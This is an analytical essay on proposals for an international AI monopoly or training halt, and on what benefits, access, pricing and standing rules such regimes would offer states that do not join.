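# What an international AI monopoly should offer states that do not join

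## What a monopoly AI regime is and which states would be outside it

An international AI monopoly is a proposed arrangement in which governments would set up one body, the monopoly developer, to build the most advanced AI and would forbid everyone else to build it. The regime is the treaty that creates this body, together with the rules that enforce its exclusive position. A state that joins and accepts the duties is a member, and every other state is an outside state, whether it stayed away, left or never got in. The ban would cover only frontier training, which is training above a set computing limit. Training is the stage at which an AI model learns from data. Companies and universities could still make smaller or specialised systems, such as software that reads medical scans.

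*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the simplest version of an AI monopoly, in which one highly secure facility would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its signatories would ban all other large training runs. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, gives a more detailed plan. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that ran early communications satellites. Nine founding members (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would finance the project, hire one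 or more existing AI companies to build AGI, and invite other states to buy in. Forethought published the plan as work in progress and called it "almost certainly off-base in the specifics".

Hausenloy and colleagues want a laboratory that starts with models no stronger than existing ones and expands only after proving them safe, while Forethought wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that the project is far enough ahead to slow down when it needs to. Forethought would also let a member train above the limit with the project's approval, if the member accepted oversight to check that the new model could not meaningfully automate AI research.

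The main reason for an AI monopoly is to end racing. A company that spends six months testing a model loses ground to one that does not. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describe how the rewards for deploying first, in market share or geopolitical leverage, can lead developers to take more risk than is good for society. Hausenloy and colleagues add that safer designs may perform worse, so open competition favours the unsafe ones. A developer with no legal competitor could wait longer before deploying. Forethought puts great weight on this extra time, and would count even a pause of a few months as a large gain.

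The other motive is control over dangerous capabilities. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that somebody has to be able to abort a training run, because a model may improve rapidly during training and auditing the finished system would come too late. Aborting a run is easier with one developer than with dozens. One developer could also delay or ban the most dangerous uses, and could more easily guard its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run.

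Both arguments hold only while the regime actually has a monopoly. If an outside state trains its own frontier models, the race resumes between that state and the regime. Outside states therefore matter to these plans, and Forethought lists as a requirement that non-participating countries actively benefit, so that they have less reason to steal model weights or to race. It also concedes that its project might be bureaucratic and might concentrate too much power.

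Unlike a monopoly, a halt would stop frontier training for everybody, with no privileged developer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want to hold off superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC paper, has also moved towards prohibition, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). Halt proposals are still relevant to a monopoly because they need the same computing limit and face the same problem of states that do not sign.

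No monopoly regime exists in December 2026. The intergovernmental body closest to one is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July. Its aims, as listed in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), are cooperation and governance, and they include no limit on training. In the United States, AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House in September, but it gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions (Görgen, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, 2026). Anything closer to a limit is still a proposal. For example, OpenAI's leaders have asked AI companies to agree among themselves how capable their systems may become (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

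### The computing limit

The proposals define their boundary by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in a training run. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Hausenloy and colleagues chose to control computing because it is physical. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which sit in buildings and draw power, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. All AI needs computing, whatever its design, and the amount used in training roughly indicates what the model will be able to do.

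Proposals differ on where to set the limit on training compute. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 2023, while Forethought suggests 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousand times higher. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Anyone can download both models. The lower limit would thus forbid runs that several laboratories have already carried out. The higher limit is 200 times the gpt-oss-120B figure and would affect far fewer runs. The choice of limit therefore determines how many outside states have anything to give up.

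A fixed limit on training compute would also allow more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a capability that needs 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP now would need about 10<sup>26</sup> in two years and 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over six. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself. A limit on training also does not count the computing a model uses while answering, which can raise its performance too.

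Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower the limit over time, and Forethought would let the project adjust it. Under either proposal, a laboratory outside the regime could be well under the limit one year and over it the next without changing what it does.

Enforcement inside member states is fairly simple in principle: governments would order cloud-computing companies to block runs above the limit. A treaty cannot bind a state that has not signed it, so Hausenloy and colleagues would have members restrict exports of AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment, which a few companies dominate. Forethought, by contrast, would let a state remain in good standing without joining if it verifiably does no frontier training and does not attack members.

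### Five kinds of outside state

States could end up outside the regime for at least five reasons, not just defiance, and the same terms are unlikely to suit them all.

The hardest case is a rival with its own AI programme. According to Dennis and colleagues, the states with frontier developers in January 2025 were mainly the United States and China, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. A state's outside option is what it can get if it refuses the regime's offer, whether from its own AI or from another supplier, and a rival's is strong. A rival would have to give up something valuable to stop its programme, and it has the engineers to use whatever it receives for its own purposes. China would start in this position under Forethought's plan. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes the United States would refuse to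 include it, but would encourage China to join later.

A hesitant state has no serious frontier programme and does not want to sign. It may hope to build an AI industry one day and suspect that the treaty would prevent it. It may dislike foreign inspectors, and Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information. It may object to the distribution of power, since the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes in Forethought's project. It may also be tempted to stay out because, if the regime does make the world safer, it benefits whether it joins or not.

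Other states might be willing to join but unable to pay. Forethought expects members to contribute money, services or goods, and only countries with more than one per cent of the investment would sit on the board of governors. It also projects that the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and one per cent of that is $10 billion. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, according to Dennis and colleagues, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent of people were online in 2023. States with so little access are very unlikely to build a rival AI, so they pose little danger to the regime, and they may have the most to gain from it.

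A state may also be outside the regime because its application was rejected, in which case it cannot improve its position by joining. Forethought's draft treaty lists whether to exclude a state that is willing to invest and obey the rules as a "major decision", which needs two-thirds of the votes. Votes are allocated by equity, and the United States and the other founders would together own 67 per cent of it, so they could exclude a willing applicant even if every other member objected. The reasons need not involve the applicant's conduct. Hausenloy and colleagues expect some tension between wide membership and security. Forethought keeps Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its place in the chip industry, to make China more likely to take part, though Taiwan could apply for ordinary membership.

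A state may also be outside the regime because it left or was expelled. The obvious precedent is nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then left it, whereas India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing. A former member, unlike a state that never joined, may take chips, trained staff and inside knowledge with it. Expulsion for cheating is also different from lawful withdrawal, and a regime that punished both alike would give states a reason not to join. Hausenloy and colleagues would apply their export controls to non-compliant signatories as well as to non-signatories, but they do not discuss a member that leaves after complying with the rules.

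A state could move between these categories or belong to two at once. A rejected applicant with good engineers might become a rival. Under Forethought's plan, China is both a rival and a state invited to join.

### What there is to share

Much of the disagreement over terms comes from people meaning different things by "the benefits of AI." Dennis and colleagues sort these benefits into three classes by the stage of production they come from.

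Development resources are the inputs for making AI: computing power, skilled people, data, and knowledge of training methods. States could pool computing, much as European governments pooled money for the particle-physics laboratory CERN, or subsidise cloud computing for developers in poor countries. These benefits do the most for a state's independence, but they are also the easiest to divert, meaning to use for a purpose the supplier forbade, such as building a rival AI system. A supplier can cut off cloud access when it sees misuse, but it cannot cut off access to a chip in somebody else's warehouse. Any one input may be of little use alone, since chips do not help a country that has nobody to run them.

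Access to AI systems means using models that someone else has built. It can come through a finished application, an API (a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the supplier's computers), or a copy of the model weights. The supplier keeps control of a model offered through an API, but nobody can recall the weights once others have copies. Access already differs by country. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withheld their chatbots from Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. It also differs by income. A $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription, the same price everywhere at that time, came to at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries.

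Financial proceeds are the money that AI earns. Companies could promise to give away profits above a very high threshold, governments could tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid, or an international fund could hold shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends. Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, whether or not it involves AI. Getting anyone to pay is difficult. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income. They also warn that powerful states could use any class of benefit to coerce recipients.

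This classification suits a world of many AI companies. A monopoly developer could also offer finished products, such as a medicine or machine that AI helped design, which a state could import without access to the model. It could share scientific results too. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the consortium's first output to be scientific results like those from AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and they note that sharing a result with one more country costs little or nothing. Results would still need checking before release, because some discoveries are dangerous in themselves.

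The last is a security assurance, a promise about what the regime will not do with its power. Forethought proposes that the project commit not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. A government that fears the monopoly more than it wants the technology might value this assurance more than cheap access to a model, if it believes the promise. Practical help with defence belongs here too. Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing AI that protects computer networks or detects new epidemics. As a precedent between rivals, they cite the tracking data that the United States gives other governments, including China, to help prevent satellite collisions.

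A regime could handle outside states' access to these benefits in three ways. Under members-only terms, outside states receive none of them. Under paid access, they may buy use of the regime's models or products at market or reduced prices. Under a humanitarian minimum, the regime supplies basic benefits to people in every state, whether or not their government has joined.

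## Benefits for members only

One argument for offering outside states nothing is that members take on heavy obligations. They give up frontier training, let foreign inspectors into their data centres and accept limits on their research. If outside states could have the same medicines and models without doing any of this, they would have little reason to join, and members might question their own decision.

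Hausenloy and colleagues apply this reasoning in MAGIC, their plan for a single international laboratory. The consortium would share its benefits among signatories, starting with scientific results (perhaps a cure for cancer) and later adding a share of the economic gains from general-purpose systems. Members would also gain some influence over a technology that a few companies now control, which Hausenloy and colleagues think would matter to developing countries that cannot rein in those companies alone. The plan calls for broad participation in the training ban but narrow participation in the most advanced research, so ordinary members would mainly receive the laboratory's output. Outside states would receive none of these benefits and would face export controls on AI chips.

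The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would halt frontier AI development rather than create a monopoly laboratory, so there would be no new frontier models to share or withhold. Members could still use AI chips to run existing models and train small ones, with inspectors monitoring any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Article I denies outside states this supervised use, "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Members could normally sell chips to one another, but any sale to an outside state would face a presumption of denial.

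In a follow-up post on states that refuse to sign, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed giving members time on the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. It also proposed banning imports of AI services from outside states, so that companies there could not undercut members' companies by skimping on safety.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a looser arrangement, led by the United States and its allies, in which private companies would keep developing frontier AI under national regulation. Members would adopt common safety rules, share benefits and coordinate export controls against non-members. The states that gain most from AI would owe benefits to others, especially members in the Global South, and recipients could choose among forms such as cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, or cash. A member that broke the rules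 could be expelled and lose access to frontier AI hardware and software.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) relies much more on penalties. It is a plan for countries that cannot compete with the United States or China to form a coalition and stop anyone, including those two, from building superintelligence. The coalition would start work once its members had at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of the world's population. It would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. A state that pursued dangerous research outside the coalition's verification system would face tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence. Members would impose each penalty together,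 so that outside states could predict it and no single member would face all the retaliation.

The argument behind these plans has four steps, some stronger than others. First, a regime can withhold the benefits of AI. Second, giving those benefits to states that do not join would reward them for staying out. Third, states outside the regime burden its members. Fourth, a state can keep shared chips or model weights after it breaks the rules.

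### Can a regime withhold the benefits?

Computing power is the easiest benefit to withhold because few companies supply it. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the specialised memory they need. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so an outside state's stock would shrink even if nobody seized any chips. MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for any other country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware if China, the United States and their close allies all belonged to the coalition.

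It is far from certain that members would control the chip supply. China is already trying to build an independent chip industry despite export controls, and O'Keefe concedes that its success would seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless China joined. The middle-power coalition would probably begin without either superpower, but if the Netherlands and South Korea were members, it would control the lithography machines and much of the memory supply.

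A regime cannot withhold models that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025, and expect that the developers of many of them will have released the weights. A monopoly developer could avoid this problem by never releasing the weights of its own models.

Scientific results are hard even for a monopoly to reserve for its members, because they spread easily. If a hundred governments have the recipe for a drug, an outside state will probably get it from one of them or work it out from the drug itself. The regime could keep the recipe secret, but that would slow its use in member states too. It could also rely on patents, but an outside state may not respect them.

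### Would free access reward staying out?

States that do not join still share in whatever safety the regime provides, so they already have some reason to leave the work to others. Giving them free access to the technology would remove their main reason to join.

Suppose a state would lose *C* by joining, counting inspections, forgone research and lost freedom of action, and that the regime's AI benefits are worth *B* to it. If outside states receive the benefits too, the state only loses by joining, so it stays out. If only members receive them, it joins whenever *B* is greater than *C*.

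This is the best argument for members-only terms, but it only justifies a gap between members and outsiders, not giving outsiders nothing. If outside states receive a fraction *p* of the benefits, a state still gains from joining whenever (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *C*. Say the benefits are worth 10 per cent of national income and joining costs 1 per cent. The regime could give outside states almost 90 per cent of the benefits, and joining would still be worthwhile. So the more valuable AI is, the smaller the share a regime needs to withhold. Complete exclusion makes most sense if the benefits are modest or membership is very burdensome.

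For a state with its own frontier programme, *C* includes giving that programme up, and it may exceed *B* even if outsiders get nothing. If staying out also brings a penalty *T*, the state joins when *B* + *T* is greater than *C*, so a large enough *T* can in principle induce a rival to join when no benefit would. But members who impose penalties lose trade and may face retaliation. According to *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, even comprehensive economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes that superintelligence is within reach and is willing to bear enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory.

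The algebra treats the regime's safety as fixed, but a large state may have a reason to join even when access is free, if it knows the regime will fail without it. The algebra also assumes that any state is free to join, so it does not cover applicants that the regime has rejected. Real governments care about prestige and alliances, so how far they respond to a gap in benefits between members and non-members is an empirical question.

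### What outside states cost the members

Members have to check that outside states are not training dangerous models, which can be expensive even if none ever do. MIRI expects this expense to discourage states from joining, especially early on, when there are many states to watch and few members to share the work. Small countries would hesitate most, because the expense is large relative to their economies and they have less intelligence infrastructure.

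MIRI has other worries about outside states. A member could secretly move its forbidden research to one. Researchers could emigrate there, and so few people can advance frontier AI that a few departures would matter. Companies under looser rules could take customers from companies in member states, which would then lobby their governments against membership.

Monitoring non-members takes resources, but how much depends more on a state's chips than on whether it has joined. A country with no large data centres needs little monitoring. Members need monitoring too. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, each member would update a register of its large chip clusters at least every 90 days, accept continuous on-site verification of how it uses them, and admit up to 20 short-notice inspections a year. An uncooperative non-member takes more resources to monitor because inspectors cannot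 get in, so members have to rely on satellites, spies and informants.

Small members would not have to do much of that work. The agreement encourages members to help detect dangerous AI activity in outside states but does not require them to. According to MIRI's *Summary*, members do not have to enforce the ban on non-signatories, though they must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to enforce it.

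If a state let inspectors in without joining, most of the extra cost would disappear. Scher and colleagues suggest such an arrangement for Taiwan, whose political status complicates membership. Taiwan would declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and open itself to inspection, much as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Any state in good standing could do the same, and monitoring would then be little reason to exclude it.

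The chip controls would also address the fear of undercutting. MIRI expects that states without large numbers of chips could not run high-end models at a competitive price. If the controls worked, few outside AI services would be left to ban, so the import ban would matter mainly in the early years, or against a state with its own chip industry. Withholding benefits would not keep researchers at home either. To keep them there, MIRI proposes threatening to arrest those who do forbidden research abroad, and funding jobs in safer research for former AI developers.

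### What a state keeps after it breaks the rules

O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a state defect from the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received, in which case the members would have helped create a new competitor.

Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by restricting chip-making equipment more tightly than chips. A member could normally buy AI chips, which last only a few years. Buying chip-making equipment would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, because a state could join, build a chip industry and then leave with years of production ahead of it. A state that wanted to withdraw would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

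A state that had decided to cheat might ignore this duty. Sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options, which they leave out of their draft: switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, and data centres in third countries, where others could seize them.

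All this is a good reason not to send chips or weights to states that inspectors cannot visit, but a weaker reason to deny outside states every benefit. O'Keefe's warning is mainly about members, since they would receive the shared assets. Remote use of a model is also much less dangerous, because the supplier can cut it off, although the customer keeps whatever it has already learned.

Even the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which is strict about who may own hardware, is fairly permissive about who may use it. Outside states could still rent chips located in member countries, where monitors would check that nobody was using them for forbidden training. Members could also ban outside states from renting chips or using AI models through an API, but Scher and colleagues present this as a possible tightening.

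### States too poor to join

Members-only terms are easiest to defend when a state has chosen not to join. Some states could not afford the $10 billion that a one per cent stake in Forethought's largest training run might cost. Excluding a country that cannot pay does not change its behaviour, and it denies benefits to people who may need them most.

The proposals mostly respond by keeping the cost of joining low. Under MIRI's proposal, wealthier members would share the costs and give technical help to lower-income members. MIRI also expects founding members, including the United States and China, to do much of the groundwork on monitoring early, when it costs most.

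MIRI's two treaty drafts split costs differently. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence. It would require every member to pay on a scale based on United Nations dues, with a minimum and a maximum. Members could also make voluntary contributions to help one another use safe AI. In return, each member would have one vote in a conference that sets policy and adopts the budget.

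Scher and colleagues would charge dues only to members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China. Poor countries could join without paying, but they would have no vote on the main decisions, and the Council's members could amend the agreement by consensus among themselves.

The other reply is that membership stays open. Hausenloy and colleagues think the consortium must commit early and credibly to letting all other nations participate. O'Keefe would admit most states that are willing to follow the rules, although he leaves undecided whether membership should be limited to democracies. Open membership does not help people whose government refuses to join or whose state has been expelled.

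Even on easy terms, membership may bring a country little. Time on a supervised computing cluster is not worth much to a country where most people are offline. O'Keefe acknowledges that many in the Global South think the benefit-sharing programmes of bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power, have fallen short of their aims. He wants likely recipients to decide which benefits would attract them and to help shape the agreement from the start. He also notes that China may offer technological aid with fewer conditions, which would give poor countries an alternative to joining that most of these plans ignore.

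### Medicine and emergencies

MAGIC, the agreement by Scher and colleagues, MIRI's follow-up post and Chips for Peace all lack a humanitarian exception for outside states, with different consequences in each case.

Limiting benefits to members matters most in MAGIC, because Hausenloy and colleagues expect medical breakthroughs to be among the first benefits and would distribute them to members. They make no provision for an epidemic in an outside state, or for a cheap treatment that its hospitals cannot get elsewhere. Yet one of their precedents for international cooperation is the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property, which they credit with letting developing countries obtain and produce life-saving medicines invented in richer countries.

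Scher and colleagues mention medicine only as something members may keep working on. Their agreement permits and encourages research on drugs and diagnosis, and lets its technical body approve larger training runs for medical technology. It does not provide for supplying the results to outside states, but its trade restrictions cover only chips and chipmaking equipment, so a company in a member state could sell an AI-designed drug anywhere.

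One trade rule could still cause trouble for hospitals. Members would need authorisation to sell advanced computer chips to outside states, including chips with no special connection to AI, and the definition of "advanced" covers chips from the 28-nanometre manufacturing generation onward. Scher and colleagues do not specify whether the rule covers chips inside finished products, such as medical scanners. The clearest protection for civilians in outside states is in the rules on using force, under which members should minimise harm to civilians and essential services wherever practical.

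The published summary of the middle-power plan also contains no exemption for food or medicine, even though its final penalty is full economic isolation. Chips for Peace is more open to helping non-members. Its requirement to distribute benefits broadly, "especially" to poorer members, does not rule out giving some to non-members, and O'Keefe considers it a moral imperative to use the gains from AI to raise living standards worldwide. He would also let non-members use high-risk models on conditions the members set together.

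Adding a medical exception would weaken the incentive to join more in some regimes than in others. MAGIC's first inducement to join is largely medical, so exempting medicine would give outside states much of what was meant to attract them. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the inducement is the right to own and run chips, which would be almost as strong an incentive even if members sent medicines to every outside state.

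## Paid access for outside states that give up frontier training

If only members receive benefits, a state that stays out and harms nobody is treated the same as a rival racing to build frontier AI, so it gains nothing from its good behaviour. Under Forethought's draft treaty, an outside state that gave up frontier training could buy access to the regime's models, trade in AI products and collect a share of the profits without joining. One that carried on training would lose all AI-related trade.

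Forethought calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite consortium. It sets out the terms in a summary in the main text and in a plain-English treaty in an appendix, and some differences between the two would matter a good deal to an outside state.

### What good standing requires and what it brings

Under the appendix, an outside state must verifiably not have tried to train a model above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP without the project's permission, and must not have launched cyberattacks or taken other aggressive action against members. The main text is less strict and lets a country qualify by agreeing to stop frontier training. The difference matters most to a state with an existing programme, because the appendix, read literally, could permanently exclude a state that had once gone over the limit, even if it had since stopped.

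Both versions cover what a country has trained, but neither makes clear whether a private company's training run counts against the country where it took place. They also leave out help given to others. A state could sell chips to a rival, or host its data centres, without training a model itself.

What a state receives depends on its status:

| | Member | Outside state in good standing | Any other outside state |
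|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | Return on its investment, plus a share of a common pool | A share of the common pool | None |
| Models | Paid access | Paid access | None |
| AI products | Can trade | Can trade | No trade |
| Frontier chips | Can buy | Not offered | None |
| Votes | In proportion to equity | Apparently none | None |
| Promise not to use AI against its sovereignty | Yes | Yes | Not promised |

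Forethought defines frontier chips as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, or anything better. An outside state in good standing could use the regime's models over the internet but would therefore struggle to build much of its own AI industry, even for systems far below the limit.

Forethought does not define AI-related trade. At first it might mean chips and software. But the project aims to build AGI, and if companies in member states used AGI to design and make most of their goods, a ban on AI-related trade would be close to a general embargo. Forethought also hopes that non-members in the chip supply chain would agree not to supply states without good standing, and it names China and Russia as possible targets.

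The sovereignty promise in the appendix covers "any country's national sovereignty" and also rules out using AI to persecute people at home. But it is listed among the benefits that only states in good standing receive, so a state that lost its standing might lose a protection that the wording extends to every country. The same list includes a fair share of "newly-valuable resources", which Forethought does not explain.

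### Why the regime would pay states that do not join

Forethought's main reason for sharing is that outside states benefiting from the arrangement have less incentive to steal model weights or race. It adds that sharing is fairer and will improve people's lives. It also describes the loss of trade as a way to get states to meet minimal safety standards even if they do not want to join.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives another reason for broad sharing. Without it, members could become overwhelmingly dominant over non-members, and Forethought is particularly concerned about non-members with nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state that expected to become powerless would have dangerous ways of resisting. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) adds that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government,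 so other countries should receive major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty.

Outside states would find it hard to rely on the draft's reassurances. Forethought proposes installing kill switches in the project's data centres and, if technically feasible, dividing the encrypted model weights among the founding members, to prevent the United States from seizing the project. Outside states would hold no switch and no part of the weights, so they would have to trust the founders to restrain one another.

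In return for these benefits, outside states would accept almost the same restraint as members, since both would have to stay below the limit unless the project approved a larger run. The extra cost of joining would be mainly money. That makes the draft less dependent on wide membership than the plans in the previous section, because the regime gets most of what it needs from a state that stays outside and in good standing. (The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals has a comparable exception, which lets its parties trade with non-parties that comply with its controls.)

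### What the profit share would be worth

Forethought would reserve 10 per cent of the project's equity for all countries in good standing, including members. Half would be split equally among them and half in proportion to population. The appendix describes outside states' share only as "a fraction of the profits", so this example assumes that 10 per cent of the equity earns 10 per cent of the profits.

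Suppose the project makes $500 billion a year, and 160 states with a combined 6 billion people are in good standing. Each half of the pool is then $25 billion. The equal half gives every state about $156 million, and the population half gives about $4.17 a person. A state of 50 million people would receive $156 million plus $208 million, or about $365 million, which is $7 a head. A state of 1 million would receive about $160 million, or $160 a head. A state of 1.4 billion, roughly the size of China or India, would receive about $6 billion, but only a little over $4 a head.

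Joining would add the right to buy some of the 23 per cent of equity that Forethought sets aside for non-founding members. A 1 per cent stake might cost about $10 billion. At this level of profit, it would earn $5 billion a year, almost 14 times what the state of 50 million gets for nothing. Even a 0.1 per cent stake, at about $1 billion, would earn $500 million a year and more than double that state's income from the project. A state with money to invest would do much better as a member. One that cannot raise $1 billion would receive only its share of the pool.

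These figures depend on a profit that nobody can predict. If the profit were $50 billion a year, the state of 50 million people would get $36 million, less than a dollar per person. Forethought also expects successive training runs, each needing finance, and a project that reinvested its earnings in them might pay out little for years.

Cheap access also conflicts with a large profit share, because every price cut reduces the profit. And part of the money would come from the outside state itself. If the project made more than about $7 of profit from each person in the state of 50 million, the state would contribute more than it received, although its people would get to use the models.

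A worse problem is that the pool is fixed, so states in good standing gain whenever another state loses that status. Removing a state of 1.4 billion people from the example raises the population payment from $4.17 to $5.43 a head, and the state of 50 million gains about $64 million a year. Members also share in the pool, so they have a financial interest when they vote on who is in good standing.

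### Who decides whether a state is in good standing

This is a major decision, like excluding a willing applicant, and Forethought gives two versions of the voting rule. The appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes, while the main text also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine).

The founders hold 67 per cent of the equity, barely more than two-thirds, so if every share counts they can decide alone under either rule. The eight smaller founders hold 15 per cent between them, a little under 2 per cent each on average. If a typical one of them voted no, the other founders would fall short of two-thirds and would need votes from non-founding members.

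Companies, however, can buy equity but cannot vote, and the 10 per cent pool probably carries no votes for outside states either, since Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If the count leaves out non-voting shares, the United States, with 52 per cent of the equity, would have two-thirds of the votes by itself once the voting shares fell to 78 per cent of the total. That would happen if the pool did not vote and companies bought 12 of the 23 percentage points on sale. It could also happen in the early years, before the project had sold most of that equity. The United States could then decide any state's standing by itself under the appendix's rule, but it would still need five other founders under the main text's rule.

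Under either rule and either way of counting, the United States can block a decision, because its 52 per cent is more than a third. Forethought does not specify whether outside states begin in good standing or need a vote to get access. If they begin in good standing, the United States could protect a friendly state that had broken the rules. If they need a vote, it could keep out a state that had obeyed them. Enforcing the regime's agreements is also a major decision, so the United States could block action against itself for breaking the sovereignty promise.

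The computing limit may be easier to change than a state's standing. The project sets the limit, and it is not on Forethought's list of major decisions, so a simple majority would probably be enough to change it. If so, the United States, which has a majority, could lower the limit that outside states must respect without any other member's consent.

The second test, on aggression, would cause the most disputes. Governments often disagree about who carried out a cyberattack, and many routinely spy on one another's networks. Forethought does not set a standard of proof, a time limit after which an attack stops counting, a procedure for regaining good standing, or an appeal. The proposal is an early draft, and an independent panel with published criteria could fill most of these gaps. But the United States would have to accept a panel that could rule against it, and Forethought gives the United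 States a majority of the votes because it doubts that the country would join on weaker terms.

### What outside states would pay

The main text promises outside states "cheap restricted" API access. The appendix promises only that they can buy access, and only to models the project has chosen to open. The list of major decisions also omits prices, so the United States could probably set them too.

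A monopoly developer could charge whatever market price earns it the most. That price depends on buyers' alternatives outside the regime, and a state that has given up frontier training has few. The developer could instead charge what the service costs, though this depends heavily on which costs are counted. Serving one more customer costs far less than training the model, so a price that included a share of a $1 trillion training run would be much higher than one that covered only electricity and hardware. It could also charge less than cost and let members bear the loss. Supplying the poorest people for free is a separate proposal, the humanitarian minimum.

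These prices can be combined by charging rich countries more than poor ones, which is called tiered pricing. Drug companies have done this for years, and *A win-win solution* (Moon, Jambert and colleagues, 2011) reviewed a decade of the results. The paper's contributors came from Harvard and Médecins Sans Frontières, an aid organisation that campaigns for cheaper medicines.

Their most detailed case is lopinavir/ritonavir, an HIV drug for which Abbott Laboratories held the patents. In 2002 Abbott set a price of $500 per patient per year for African countries and the least developed countries elsewhere. Other countries had to negotiate one by one. Abbott's price to Médecins Sans Frontières programmes in China was $5,000 in 2005. Honduras paid $7,775 in 2006, about six times as much as Brazil, although Brazil's income per head was four times higher. Brazil had a bigger market and could credibly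 threaten a compulsory licence, which lets other manufacturers make a drug without the patent holder's consent. Later in the decade Abbott offered about 40 of the excluded countries a price of $2,200, then cut it to $1,000 after Thailand issued such a licence in January 2007.

The lowest price stayed at $500 for seven years. In 2009 a generic version became available at $470, and within weeks Abbott cut its price to $440.

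An AI monopoly would remove both pressures that lowered these prices. No generic manufacturer could enter the market, and a state that wanted to keep its good standing could not threaten to build its own frontier system. Most outside states would be in the same bargaining position as Honduras.

A single seller sometimes charges less than competing sellers would. Few patients took Eli Lilly's two drugs for resistant tuberculosis, yet Lilly's prices stayed below those of the generic versions. Lilly charged $1.02 a vial for one of them, capreomycin, in 2001 and later raised the price to $4. When it stopped supplying the drug, the next manufacturer quoted $8. Because training a frontier model costs so much, a monopoly developer could probably also undercut several small competitors if it chose to.

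If the monopoly sold access "at cost", somebody would have to check the cost. In 2001 Novartis offered a malaria drug at cost, for $2.40 a treatment. The price did not change for five years, then fell to $1.80 once donors could buy a generic version. Moon and colleagues conclude that at-cost offers need independent verification.

Gilead Sciences has given six generic manufacturers royalty-free licences to supply a specific set of countries with lenacapavir, its injection that prevents HIV infection. According to ABC News' *Approval of cheap version of HIV-prevention shot raises hopes in low-income countries* (2026), the generic should cost $40 a year in 120 low- and middle-income countries, while Gilead's list price in the United States, where its patent still applies, is $28,218. A monopoly developer could not easily copy this arrangement, because licensing other companies to run its models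 would mean giving them the weights.

### Resale between price levels

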